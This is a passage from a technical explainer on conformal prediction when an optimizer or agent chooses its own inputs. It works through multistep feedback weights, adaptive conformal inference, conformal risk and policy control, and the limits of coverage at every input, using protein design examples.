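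One design campaign would also provide little evidence about average coverage. Each of the 2,000 fluorescence trials drew new training data and a single design. A laboratory usually has one training set, so if it made a hundred designs, their intervals would all depend on the same predictor and the same chance variation in the training data. Twenty misses out of a hundred would be a problem for the laboratory, but would not show that the method's coverage falls below 90% on average over training sets.

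## What changes when the optimizer learns from its own choices over many rounds?

An engineer usually measures the proposed sequence, adds the result to her data, refits the predictor and searches again. From the second proposal onwards, she has chosen some of her training data using earlier versions of the predictor. Fannjiang and colleagues derive their feedback weights by assuming that all the training data are independent draws from the library, so their guarantee covers only the first proposal.

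### A campaign of three readings

Suppose the library contains only proteins A and B, in equal numbers. The predictor gives each protein the average of its readings, or 2.0 for a protein with no readings. The optimizer proposes the protein with the higher prediction with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2.

1. The engineer draws a protein at random, gets A, and measures 2.4.
2. The optimizer proposes A. The new reading is 1.8, so A's average falls to 2.1.
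3. The optimizer proposes A again, and the engineer wants an interval for the next reading.

She tests the candidate value 2.3. To find the one-step weights, she treats each of the three readings in turn as the last one and computes the probability that the optimizer would have proposed A after the other two. The other two average 2.05, 2.10 or 2.35, always above the 2.0 predicted for B, so this probability is always 0.8. Each reading therefore gets one third of the total weight.

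These shares don't reflect how the engineer got her second reading. If A had read 1.8 in the first round, the optimizer would have favored B and proposed A with a probability of only 0.2. So the 1.8 reading is less likely than the others to have come first, and more likely to have come last.

Prinster and colleagues point out that the one-round proof assumes the probability of each input depends on the values of the other examples but not on their order. This assumption fails over many rounds because the second proposal depends on the first reading but not on the third, which has not been taken yet.

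### Weighting every ordering

Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can achieve its stated coverage for data with any joint distribution that has a density, even if the data are not independent or exchangeable. To achieve this coverage, the engineer must weight each possible ordering of the data by its probability.

Let f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) be the density of obtaining the examples in that order, where the last one is the new input with its outcome. Suppose someone shuffles the examples. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that example i came last is

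wᵢ = (sum of f over all orderings that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orderings).

With wᵢ as the share of example i, the cutoff and the rest of the proof are the same as for a known covariate shift. The engineer's method for computing scores still must not depend on the order of the examples.

If the data are exchangeable, f has the same value for every ordering. Each example comes last in n! of the (n + 1)! orderings, so its share is 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. Prinster and colleagues say their result was already implicit in the 2019 paper that introduced weighted conformal prediction. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same generalization in terms of likelihood ratios between orderings. The engineer needs only these ratios, because any common factor in f cancels.

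Under multistep feedback, f is a product of two parts:

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊ₜ) = ∏ p(xⱼ | z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁) × ∏ p(yⱼ | xⱼ).

The product of the p(yⱼ | xⱼ) is the same in every ordering because the relationship between sequence and brightness doesn't change between rounds. The product therefore cancels, so the engineer doesn't need to know that relationship. She needs only the probability of each proposal given the data before it, which her optimizer determines.

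For the three readings of A, there are six orderings. The table gives the probability of getting A in each round.

| Order of readings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 1.8, 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.8, 2.4, 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2.4, 2.3, 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 2.3, 2.4, 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 2.3, 1.8, 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
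| 1.8, 2.3, 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 1.44. Orderings that end with 1.8 contribute 0.64 of this, so 1.8 gets a 44% share. Orderings that end with 2.3 contribute 0.40, or 28%, and so do those that end with 2.4. The average value of the last reading is then 2.11, compared with 2.17 under the one-step weights. The one-step average is too bright because its weights don't account for the fact that a protein usually needs a good early reading to be proposed again.

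The guarantee holds for each round separately, on average over repetitions of the whole campaign. With ten rounds at 90% coverage, the engineer could expect one miss per campaign. If she wants a 90% probability that all ten intervals contain the true values, a Bonferroni correction gives α = 0.01 in each round, which requires at least 99 calibration examples even for an unshifted input.

### Too many orderings

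To use the theorem, an engineer generally has to know f and evaluate it for every ordering. Engineers usually can't know f, which is why people use conformal prediction. Multistep feedback is an exception if the optimizer draws its proposals from an explicit formula.

The number of orderings is still a problem, since even twenty examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The engineer's n initial examples are independent draws from one distribution, so their order among themselves doesn't matter. This reduces the number of terms she must compute after t rounds to (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). For 32 initial examples, that is about 52 million terms after five rounds and about 5 × 10¹⁵ after ten.

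Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the proposal probabilities from the last d rounds. With d = 1, example i gets a weight of p(xᵢ | all the others), the one-step weight for a uniform library. With d = 2, the weight is

p(xᵢ | all the others) × Σⱼ p(xⱼ | all except i and j),

where the sum runs over every other example j that could have come second to last. This formula gives the exact shares in the three-reading campaign, which had only two proposals. In longer campaigns it is an approximation, and the strict guarantee no longer applies.

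With 16 initial calibration examples, computing the weights took about 0.0016 seconds at d = 3, 0.66 seconds at d = 5 and 14 seconds at d = 6. From there, each additional round multiplies the time by about 20, so d = 10 would take roughly a month.

### Tests over many rounds

Prinster and colleagues tested the approximate weights on the 8,192 fluorescent proteins that Fannjiang and colleagues had used, with one proposal per round. They also tested them in active learning, where the agent favoured inputs its model was most uncertain about. This test used four public datasets, on aerofoil noise, crime, medical spending and blog posts. The target coverage was 90% throughout.

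| Task | Predictor | Initial examples | Rounds | Repetitions | Past rounds used (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, full conformal | Ridge regression | 32 | 5 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Protein design, split conformal | Neural network | 32 for training, 32 for calibration | 10 | 500 | 3 or 4 |
| Active learning, split conformal | Gaussian process | 64 for training, 16 for calibration | 70 | 350 | 3 |

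Coverage with the multistep weights stayed at or above the target in all three experiments, while ordinary conformal intervals and intervals with one-step weights both lost coverage. In the ridge regression test, the one-step intervals met the target in rounds 1 and 5 but fell short in rounds 2, 3 and 4, where the multistep intervals were wider. For the neural network, using four past rounds instead of three made almost no difference.

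Starting with more data made coverage worse for the simpler methods. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a better predictor lets the optimizer propose more extreme sequences. A larger first batch may therefore not remove the need for the multistep correction.

Some of the split conformal intervals were infinite because the new example's share exceeded α. To prevent this, Prinster and colleagues capped the proposal probabilities. They replaced exp(λu(x)), where u(x) is the attractiveness of input x, with the smaller of exp(λu(x)) and a bound B. B was the largest value that kept the one-step share of any proposal below α. In the active learning tests, this eliminated infinite intervals without losing coverage over 70 rounds. The predictor sometimes improved more slowly at first, but its final error was similar on most datasets. The bound rose as data accumulated, so the agent explored slowly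 at first.

### Conformal sets inside Bayesian optimization

In these protein tests, the engineer could use the intervals to judge how far to trust a proposal, but the intervals did not affect which sequence the optimizer proposed. Stanton and colleagues had earlier built conformal sets into the search itself. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the model's probabilities to compute the expected benefit of measuring each input, then proposes the input with the highest expected benefit. Their version changes the probabilities used in this calculation.

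1. For a possible input x, build a conformal set of outcomes at miscoverage level α.
2. Spread a probability of 1 − α evenly over the outcomes in the set. Divide the remaining α among the other outcomes in proportion to the model's own probabilities.
3. Compute the expected benefit of x from these new probabilities.
4. If x is so far from the data that its set contains every outcome, give it a value of zero.

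Step 4 keeps the search near the data because it ranks almost any nearby input with some predicted improvement above a distant one. A smaller α restricts the search more, and α = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian optimization. Stanton and colleagues replaced the sharp boundary of the conformal set with a smooth one so the optimizer could follow gradients.

Stanton and colleagues have to estimate the likelihood ratios with a classifier, which requires sample proposals. But the proposals depend on the conformal sets, which depend on the ratios. They therefore start by setting every ratio to 1, sample some proposals, update the classifier, and repeat with the new estimates. To save time, they use one design distribution for all the swapped datasets, which amounts to using the weights for standard covariate shift.

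On the two artificial functions of 20 variables, the conformal sets' coverage on the chosen inputs stayed close to its target, whereas the coverage of the model's own intervals had varied widely. The target was 1 − 1/√n for n data points, which is only 80% with 25 points and 90% with 100. The search found about equally good inputs with and without the conformal sets. In a task that selected compounds by how strongly they bind to a dopamine receptor, the conformal sets also improved coverage without slowing the search.

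Conformal sets improved the search in two tests where the measurement noise varied between inputs but was modeled as constant. The conformal version found better inputs with fewer measurements than two methods designed for varying noise, which had to measure each input several times.

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that these results have no guarantee after the first round. In an appendix, they argue informally that the order of the data doesn't matter, since each proposal treats all earlier observations alike. But the three-reading campaign has the same property, and some orderings of its data are still more likely than others because a proposal can depend on earlier readings but not on later ones.

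Permutation weights extend the guarantee to later rounds only if the engineer knows the proposal probabilities. For a gradient search, she would have to estimate them for both the data she has and its reorderings. Even the first-round guarantee is approximate here, because the ratios are estimates and the prediction sets have smoothed boundaries.

### Widening the intervals after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference needs no weights. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the miscoverage level after each outcome instead. Let αₜ be the level in round t, and let errₜ be 1 if the interval misses and 0 if it doesn't. The next level is

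αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target and the step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches α whatever the data are, even if an adversary picks every outcome to make the method fail. The proof takes two steps. First, αₜ can't go below −γ or above 1 + γ. Once it is negative, the interval contains every outcome and can't miss, so the level rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Then, adding up the updates over T rounds gives

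αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses), with t = T.

The left-hand side is bounded, so dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The argument doesn't use the distribution of the inputs, the proposal probabilities or even a fixed law P(Y | X), so it also covers an optimizer that learns from its own choices. But it requires allowing intervals to be infinite. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to safety analysis with learned models of an environment, states the guarantee only for unclipped levels. If an engineer keeps αₜ from going below, say, 0.01, an adversary can make every interval miss.

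Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. Ordinary conformal intervals lost coverage for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis and on election night as the reporting counties moved from one time zone to the next. The adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90% in both cases. These sequences had thousands of rounds, far more than most design campaigns have.

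With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound on the miss rate's distance from its target is 181/T. The bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and falls to one point after 18,100. For a campaign of ten or even seventy rounds, it is greater than 1, so it places no limit on the miss rate. If every new error is larger than all the earlier ones, the method can miss 23 times in a row before it returns an infinite interval.

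Adaptive conformal inference lost coverage in Prinster and colleagues' active learning tests. On the aerofoil data, a larger step size γ made coverage worse over 25 rounds, even though it tightens the bound and so should help in a short campaign. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the calibration data kept changing, so corrections for past misses were out of date by the time the method applied them.

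### An average does not protect a single choice

Long-run coverage can meet its target exactly while the intervals fail on the choices that matter most. Suppose an agent repeatedly makes nine routine choices followed by one high-stakes choice. Suppose also that when the level αₜ is close to 0.1, its intervals are wide enough for every routine outcome but too narrow for every high-stakes one. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the nine hits raise the level to 0.1045 and the miss lowers it back to 0.1. The cycle can then repeat forever, with exactly 90% coverage in the long run but zero coverage on high-stakes choices.

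Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give a more extreme example. A method that ignores the data and returns either every possible outcome or none can also have an average coverage of exactly 1 − α. They propose adding up the sizes of the gaps between coverage and the target in each round, so that too much coverage in one round can't make up for too little in another. Their method recalibrates when it detects drift in recent coverage. However, its guarantee assumes that data are independent across rounds, which excludes an optimizer that learns from earlier results.

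In practice the adaptive method may do better than its guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested a later version, which also adjusts its step size, on real data and found coverage close to 90% at nearly every level of αₜ. For those datasets, this is evidence against critics' objection that the method might get the right average only by overcorrecting after each run of hits or misses, which would make its intervals cover too often when αₜ is low and too rarely when αₜ is high. The test doesn't separate high-stakes rounds from routine ones.

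The update also requires the engineer to see each outcome before she needs the next interval. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in large batches as open problems. If she orders a hundred designs at once, all hundred intervals have to use the same αₜ, however many miss. If she doesn't make a sequence, she never learns whether its interval was right. For her first design, she has no earlier outcomes to update from, so with α₁ = α the method returns the ordinary conformal interval, with no correction for the optimizer's choice.

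## Can calibration data decide how far an optimizer may go?

An engineer can use a valid interval to decide whether to trust a proposal. She may also want to use her data to tune the optimizer, for instance by estimating how often its proposals fail at several values of λ and choosing the highest λ with an acceptable failure rate. Each estimate may be sound on its own, but the choice favours settings whose failure rate she happened to underestimate, which is the same optimizer's curse that affects the choice of sequences.

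Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, and each of ten settings really fails 15% of the time. In 100 trials, each setting has about a 10% chance of showing ten failures or fewer. If the ten estimates are independent, the chance that at least one setting looks acceptable is about 65%. Estimating all ten rates from the same data makes the errors correlated, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

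As *Conformal Policy Control* points out, conformal intervals lose their guarantee for the same reason if she uses them to pick the optimizer's policy, meaning its probability distribution over actions in each situation. (The engineer's actions are the sequences she might propose, so her design distribution is a policy.)

### Keeping the optimizer near familiar inputs

Researchers have long tried to prevent an optimizer from straying too far from what is known. One approach charges the optimizer for moving away from a reference policy π₀. It maximizes

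average predicted reward − τ × KL(π, π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over actions drawn from the new policy π. The solution makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the predicted reward of action a. With a uniform reference policy and λ = 1/τ, this is the exponential rule from the earlier sections.

Trust-region methods set a limit rather than a penalty. They cap how much each update can change the policy, or confine the search to a region around known good inputs. Conservative predictors give lower values to actions unlike those in the data, so the optimizer is less likely to choose them. Safe Bayesian optimization avoids inputs that a model predicts may be unsafe, so its safety depends on the model's accuracy.

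Limiting the new policy's divergence from the reference policy limits harm, but the same limit can lead to very different failure rates in different problems. Suppose the reference policy's proposals fail 5% of the time, and the new policy moves at most a tenth of the probability to other sequences (a divergence of 0.02 or less ensures this). The new policy's failure rate is then at most 15%. It reaches 15% only if a full tenth of the probability moves from sequences that never fail to sequences that always do. If the probability moves between equally reliable sequences, the rate stays at 5%.

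A weight τ or a penalty on unfamiliar actions is even harder to translate into a failure rate. In practice, someone has to try several values and count the failures, which uses up experiments and requires running policies not yet known to be safe.

### Conformal risk control

With conformal risk control, the user can choose a setting θ directly from a stated tolerance. The method replaces the misses of conformal prediction with any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a patient's tumour that a scan-reading program fails to mark. The average loss is called the risk, and α is now the highest risk the user accepts. If higher values of θ never increase the loss on any example, the user chooses θ as follows.

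1. For each θ, add up the losses on the n calibration examples.
2. Add 1, the worst possible loss, for the new example.
3. Divide by n + 1, and choose the smallest θ for which the result is at most α.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the calibration losses must total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and θ is the interval width, this is split conformal prediction.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof. Someone who could see all n + 1 losses would choose the smallest θ at which the average loss is at most α. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that θ is at most α. The user can't see the new example's loss and assumes it is as large as possible, so they choose the same θ or a higher one. A higher θ can't increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

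That last step fails for many useful losses. Suppose a medical answer contains two true claims, with confidence scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and a false one with a score of 0.9. A program removes claims scoring below a threshold, and the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. As the threshold rises, the loss increases from 1/3 to 1/2 to 1, then drops to 0 when no claims remain.

*Conformal Policy Control* uses a more cautious rule for such losses. It starts at the safest setting and moves towards bolder ones, stopping before the adjusted average first exceeds α. This keeps the rule from selecting a bold setting just because its estimate dips below α, but it does not guarantee that the risk is at most α. The paper's counterexample has three examples and four settings, with α = 20% and a maximum loss of 30%. The losses are as follows.

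| Example | Boldest setting | Second | Third | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Q | 15% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| R | 15% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Two of the three examples are calibration data and the other is new. The adjusted average is at most 20% when the two calibration losses add up to no more than 30%. If R is new, the rule chooses the third setting, because P and Q allow that setting but not the second. If Q is new, it chooses the second setting, and if P is new, it chooses the boldest. The new example's loss at the chosen setting is 30% in all three cases.

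The rule fails here because the chosen setting depends so strongly on which example is missing. Angelopoulos formalizes this by comparing the user's rule with one that uses all n + 1 examples. If leaving out one example raises the average loss on that example by at most s, and the full-data rule has a risk of at most α − s, then the user's risk is at most α. For losses that vary smoothly with the setting and cross α steeply at a single point, s shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For arbitrary bounded losses on a fixed grid of settings, including one that never causes any loss, the excess risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead adds a margin that covers the whole grid at once, which is typically larger but does not require the rule to be stable.

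### A cap on the likelihood ratio

In protein design, the setting λ usually can't change the loss. If cells can't produce a certain protein, changing λ won't help. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang, Stanton and four colleagues, therefore uses λ to control how often the policy chooses each action.

1. Start with a reference policy π₀ whose risk is at most α, and calibration data from it.
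2. Train an optimized policy π₁ in any way, without using the calibration data.
3. For a cap β, define a new policy whose probability for each action is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a) and β × π₀(a). A small β gives the reference policy, and a large one gives the optimized policy.
4. Estimate the new policy's risk by weighting each calibration loss by the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the reference policy. Add the worst possible loss for the next action, with the largest weight that any action could have.
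5. Repeat with higher values of β, and keep the last one before the estimate exceeds α.
6. Draw actions from the capped policy.

Suppose the engineer can propose four sequences, A to D, and a proposal fails if the cells don't produce the protein. She tolerates a failure rate of up to 15% and has tested 400 proposals from her reference policy.

| Sequence | Predicted brightness | Reference policy | Optimized policy | Likelihood ratio | Failures in the data |
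|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 4 of 200 |
| B | 2.4 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 6 of 120 |
| C | 2.9 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 6 of 60 |
| D | 3.4 | 5% | 40% | 8 | 10 of 20 |

The optimized policy proposes D 40% of the time, and D fails half the time. At β = 2.4, the cap affects only D. The weights are 0.2, 0.67, 2 and 2.4, up to a constant that cancels. The weighted failures add up to 0.8 + 4 + 12 + 24 = 40.8, and the worst-case next proposal adds 2.4, which makes 43.2. The total weight, including the next proposal, is 290.4, so the estimated failure rate is 43.2/290.4, or 14.9%.

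| Cap β | A | B | C | D | Average predicted brightness | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.33 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 2.57 | 10.8% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 43% | 14% | 2.70 | 13.8% |
| 2.4 | 14% | 28% | 42% | 17% | 2.72 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 40% | 20% | 2.75 | 16.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.91 | 25.7% |

If she raises β in steps of 0.1, she stops at 2.4. The capped policy gives about two thirds of the optimized policy's improvement in predicted brightness.

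The search can be overcautious. If C failed 40% of the time and D never did, the estimated failure rate would rise to about 19% at β = 2 and then fall to 14.9% at β = 8. The optimized policy would meet the tolerance, but the search would already have stopped near β = 1.

The engineer can sample from the capped policy by rejection sampling. She draws a proposal from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability β divided by its likelihood ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. At β = 2.4 she accepts every A, B and C but only 30% of the Ds, which amounts to 72% of proposals overall. When the cap is low, drawing proposals from the reference policy and rejecting some of those is more efficient. Neither version requires the constant that makes the capped probabilities add up to 1. She can also change her tolerance later without retraining either policy.

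### The guarantee and its assumptions

For losses between 0 and B, the theorem states that

risk ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap β when one example replaces another in the calibration data. In the four-sequence case, one more failure among the Ds would lower the cap from 2.4 to 2.1, a relative change of 14%, while one more failure among the As would not change it. If the average change were 3%, the theorem would limit the failure rate to 15% + 0.85 × 3%, or about 17.6%.

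The extra term comes from the same problem as in the three-example table. Given all the examples in shuffled order, any fixed cap that is cautious enough has a risk of at most α. But the engineer's cap depends on which examples are in her calibration data, so each possible next proposal comes with a slightly different cap. She doesn't know ε in advance, so she can't treat her stated tolerance as the bound. If she can bound how much a single example could change the cap, she could aim for a lower α to compensate.

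Doubling the cap β can at most double or halve the probability of any action, so a small change in β can't change the policy much. This holds whatever the losses are, so the engineer needs no assumption about how smoothly the world responds to her policy.

The other assumptions are:

- The reference policy's risk must really be at most α. An earlier deployment or even random choice will do if its risk is acceptable, but someone has to know that it is.
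- The losses must have a known upper limit.
- Any action that one policy might take must have some probability under the others. Mixing a small share of the reference policy into the optimized one achieves this.
- The cautious estimate for the reference policy must itself be no more than α. The engineer can check this. If it fails, she keeps using the reference policy, but the theorem does not cover that case.
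- The situations in which the agent acts must come from the same distribution as before, and an action's consequences in a given situation must not change. An agent that influences how people respond to it could violate this.
- The weights must be exact.

Exact weights are impractical to compute after several rounds, so in their experiments the researchers treated all past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. This approximation is fast to compute but has no proven guarantee. They also estimated the largest possible weight from a sample, which could miss a rare action with a larger weight.

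Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over situations and calibration data.

### Experiments with risk control

The first test in *Conformal Policy Control* used the cautious search on its own, without capping a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which GPT-4o had split into claims. The researchers removed claims with low confidence scores and tried to limit the share of false claims among the rest. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every target they tried. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives with guarantees, and often many more.

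The second test was active learning with a tolerance of 0.2, on data about a robot arm, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers defined infeasible records so that an uncertainty-seeking learner would tend to pick them. Capping the policy kept the share of infeasible picks at the target while the predictor's error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

The third test was closest to protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial function scored them and ruled some out as infeasible. The researchers retrained the model on the results after each round. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Capping the policy kept that share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer evaluations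 were wasted. A tolerance of 0.6 still allows most proposals to be infeasible, so this result supports control more as a way to save experiments than as a way to prevent serious harm.

Another experiment compared the method with constrained Bayesian optimization, which learns a model of which inputs are feasible and avoids the others. The problem had two input variables and a violation tolerance of 0.4. The baseline exceeded this tolerance at all three sampling temperatures tested. Lowering the temperature seemed to reduce violations slightly in early rounds, but nothing indicated which temperature, if any, would achieve 0.4. Adding the cap kept violations well below 0.4 at all three temperatures, and the optimizer found inputs about as good as the baseline's or better.

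### Control with high probability

A limit on average risk still allows a few calibration sets to produce very risky policies. If nine in ten calibration sets lead to a policy with a 5% risk and the tenth leads to one with a 55% risk, the average is 10%. Someone who will deploy only one policy may prefer a guarantee that its risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. Seldonian algorithms, an older family of methods, give this kind of guarantee. They return a policy only when there is enough evidence that it meets the constraint, but they can't reduce the risk of a policy that someone else has trained.

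Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for this guarantee when the agent keeps learning from its own choices. They start with a finite list of candidate policies, which might differ only in sampling temperature, and estimate the risk of each. They then look for a margin q large enough that, with probability 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ estimated risk + q for every candidate at once.

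Any candidate whose estimate plus q is at most α is then acceptable. The engineer can choose whichever has the highest reward, because the margin covers all of them. If no candidate passes, she uses a known safe policy.

A Bonferroni correction would also cover all the candidates, but it doesn't account for how similar their errors are. If there are ten candidates, each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni margin is 4.7 points. The smallest sufficient margin is 4.6 points if the errors are independent and 2.6 points if they are identical. Candidates that share calibration data and differ in only one setting often have nearly identical errors.

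The true errors are unknown, so Guo and colleagues simulate them. They draw a standard normal random number for each calibration example and multiply the example's contribution to every candidate's estimation error by that number. They then sum the results for each candidate and record the largest sum. They repeat this many times and use the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded maxima as the margin. Ordinary resampling of the data would not work, because each observation influenced which ones came later.

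The theorem guarantees only that the simulated margin approaches the correct one as the amount of data grows, so it doesn't limit the failure probability after any particular number of rounds. It also requires every policy to give every action at least some minimum probability, and the policies that collect the data to settle around a fixed policy. An optimizer that keeps moving into new regions of the input space violates the second requirement.

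The method also needs weights that account for the order the data arrived in. Guo and colleagues approximate these weights by tabulating the probability that each round's policy gave to each action, then rescaling the table until every row and column adds up to 1. In a check with 70 examples, the approximation gave an estimated risk of 2.6%, compared with 2.4% for exact weights based on the same policies.

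The researchers tested the method on three tasks:

- Diagnosing breast cancer while missing at most 4% of malignant cases.
- Choosing among six assets while picking the worst one at most 10% of the time.
- Answering multiple-choice safety questions with a small language model that could decline to answer, with errors in at most 10% of its answers.

The allowed failure probability δ was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.2 for the third. In all three, the selected policies stayed within the tolerance in at least the required share of runs and had lower average risk than any of the alternatives. This reduced reward somewhat on the diagnosis and question-answering tasks, but hardly at all on the investment task. The question-answering test involved no feedback, since the researchers had fixed the sequence of models beforehand. The diagnosis test began with only 50 examples, split between training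 and calibration. Its early success is an empirical result for that dataset, since a theorem about unlimited data doesn't guarantee success with so few examples.

On the medical answers, the cautious search from *Conformal Policy Control* again kept the average share of false claims near its target, but not reliably for individual calibration sets. The method of Guo and colleagues was reliable for individual sets. Learn-then-Test, an older method that tests each candidate separately, was too, but it removed many more true claims.

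Learn-then-Test assumes that the calibration data come from the distribution in which the policy will operate. On the safety questions, it was so cautious that it met the tolerance in nearly every run, even at δ = 0.4, which required it to do so in only 60% of runs. But with 4,096 calibration examples from the first model instead of 512, it exceeded the tolerance in later rounds, because the larger set came from a policy that was no longer in use.

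## Can any guarantee cover every input an optimizer might pick?

Almost every correction so far requires the engineer to know how the optimizer chooses its inputs. She wouldn't need to know this if her intervals had 90% coverage at each input, because the optimizer's choices could not then lower her coverage unless they depended on her calibration data. But *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no method can guarantee such coverage for all data distributions unless its intervals are nearly always infinitely wide.

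### Why coverage at every input is impossible

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in a small region around an input x. The engineer has 1,000 measurements and wants an interval for the brightness at x. The region is so small that a random input has a one in a million chance of falling inside it. In the first world, brightness in the region is always close to 2. In the second, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000.

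There is a 99.9% chance that none of her measurements falls in the region, and in that case her data look the same in both worlds. So if her method tends to return a short interval for x in the first world, it also does so in the second. In the second world, an interval of width 1 contains the truth at most 0.1% of the time. To reach 90% coverage there, the method must return a wider interval about 90% of the time, and so it must do the same in the first world. The argument works for any width, because we can make the region smaller and the range of outcomes larger. At a typical x, the interval must therefore be infinite at least 90% of the time.

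Yes-or-no outcomes are no easier to cover. Vovk shows that each answer must be in the prediction set at least 90% of the time, so a set for whether a protein is toxic must contain both answers at least 80% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar negative results for less variable quantities, namely the average and median outcome at a given input.

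The theorem has an exception for inputs that can recur exactly. For these, the engineer can rely on earlier readings of the same input alone. Every sequence in a finite library qualifies, but the exception rarely helps, because getting nine readings of a one-in-a-million sequence would take around nine million random measurements.

Assumptions about the data can also avoid the problem. Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the stated coverage at every input as the amount of data grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. With limited data, it guarantees coverage only on average within regions the user chooses in advance.

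### A limit on how far coverage can fall

The engineer can still get a guarantee if the optimizer doesn't concentrate too much on any input. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the library, p̃(x) its probability under the design distribution, and m(x) the probability that the interval for x misses. If no input is more than β times as likely under the design distribution as in the library, then

miss rate on designs = Σ p̃(x) m(x) ≤ β × Σ p(x) m(x) ≤ βα.

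The bound requires only the largest likelihood ratio, not the ratio for each input. It holds even if the optimizer has used the calibration data, as long as the ratio stays below β for every possible calibration set.

When an optimizer picks one of N random draws, no input is more than N times as likely to be picked as it is to come up in a single draw. A predictor with a miss rate of α on single draws therefore has a miss rate of at most Nα on the picked inputs, however the optimizer chooses. This is the same limit as in a Bonferroni correction. With α = 0.001 and N = 100, it is 10%.

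How close the miss rate comes to the limit depends on which sequences the intervals miss. Suppose they miss exactly 0.1% of the library. In the worst case, these are the sequences with the highest predictions, perhaps because the predictor greatly overestimates them. The interval for the top-rated draw then misses whenever the pool contains any of these sequences.

| Draws N | Limit Nα | Actual, if the top-rated 0.1% miss | Actual, if misses are unrelated to predictions |
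|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | No limit | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

An optimizer can therefore undo a 99.9% guarantee merely by choosing from a large enough pool.

For an optimizer that reweights library sequences by exp(λ × prediction), the ratio at x is exp(λf(x)) divided by the library average of that expression. The average is at least exp(λ × average prediction), so

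β ≤ exp(λ × (highest prediction − average prediction)).

If the highest prediction is 3.4 and the average is 2.0, β is at most 16 at λ = 2, and the miss rate at α = 0.001 is at most 1.6%. At λ = 6, the limit on β rises to about 4,400. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 10% would then require an α of about 0.00002 and more than 44,000 calibration sequences. For a search that always returns a single best sequence, β is usually too large for the bound to be informative.

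The βα bound can be very loose when only a few inputs have large ratios. Pournaderi's rare subgroup has a ratio of 21 but makes up only about 1% of new inputs. At α = 0.05, βα is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the miss rate at all. But the miss rate on new inputs would be highest if all the misses fell on the 5% of past inputs with the highest ratios. Those inputs make up just under 6% of the new ones, so the miss rate is at most 6%. To use this tighter bound, the engineer must know how the ratios are distributed as well as their maximum.

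### The cost in width

The engineer can apply the bound by building her intervals at α/β instead of α. Their miss rate is then at most α under every shift that makes no input more than β times as likely. The table shows how much wider the intervals become for α = 0.1. The last two columns give the width relative to an ordinary 90% interval, for normally distributed errors and for exponentially distributed absolute errors, where large errors are more common.

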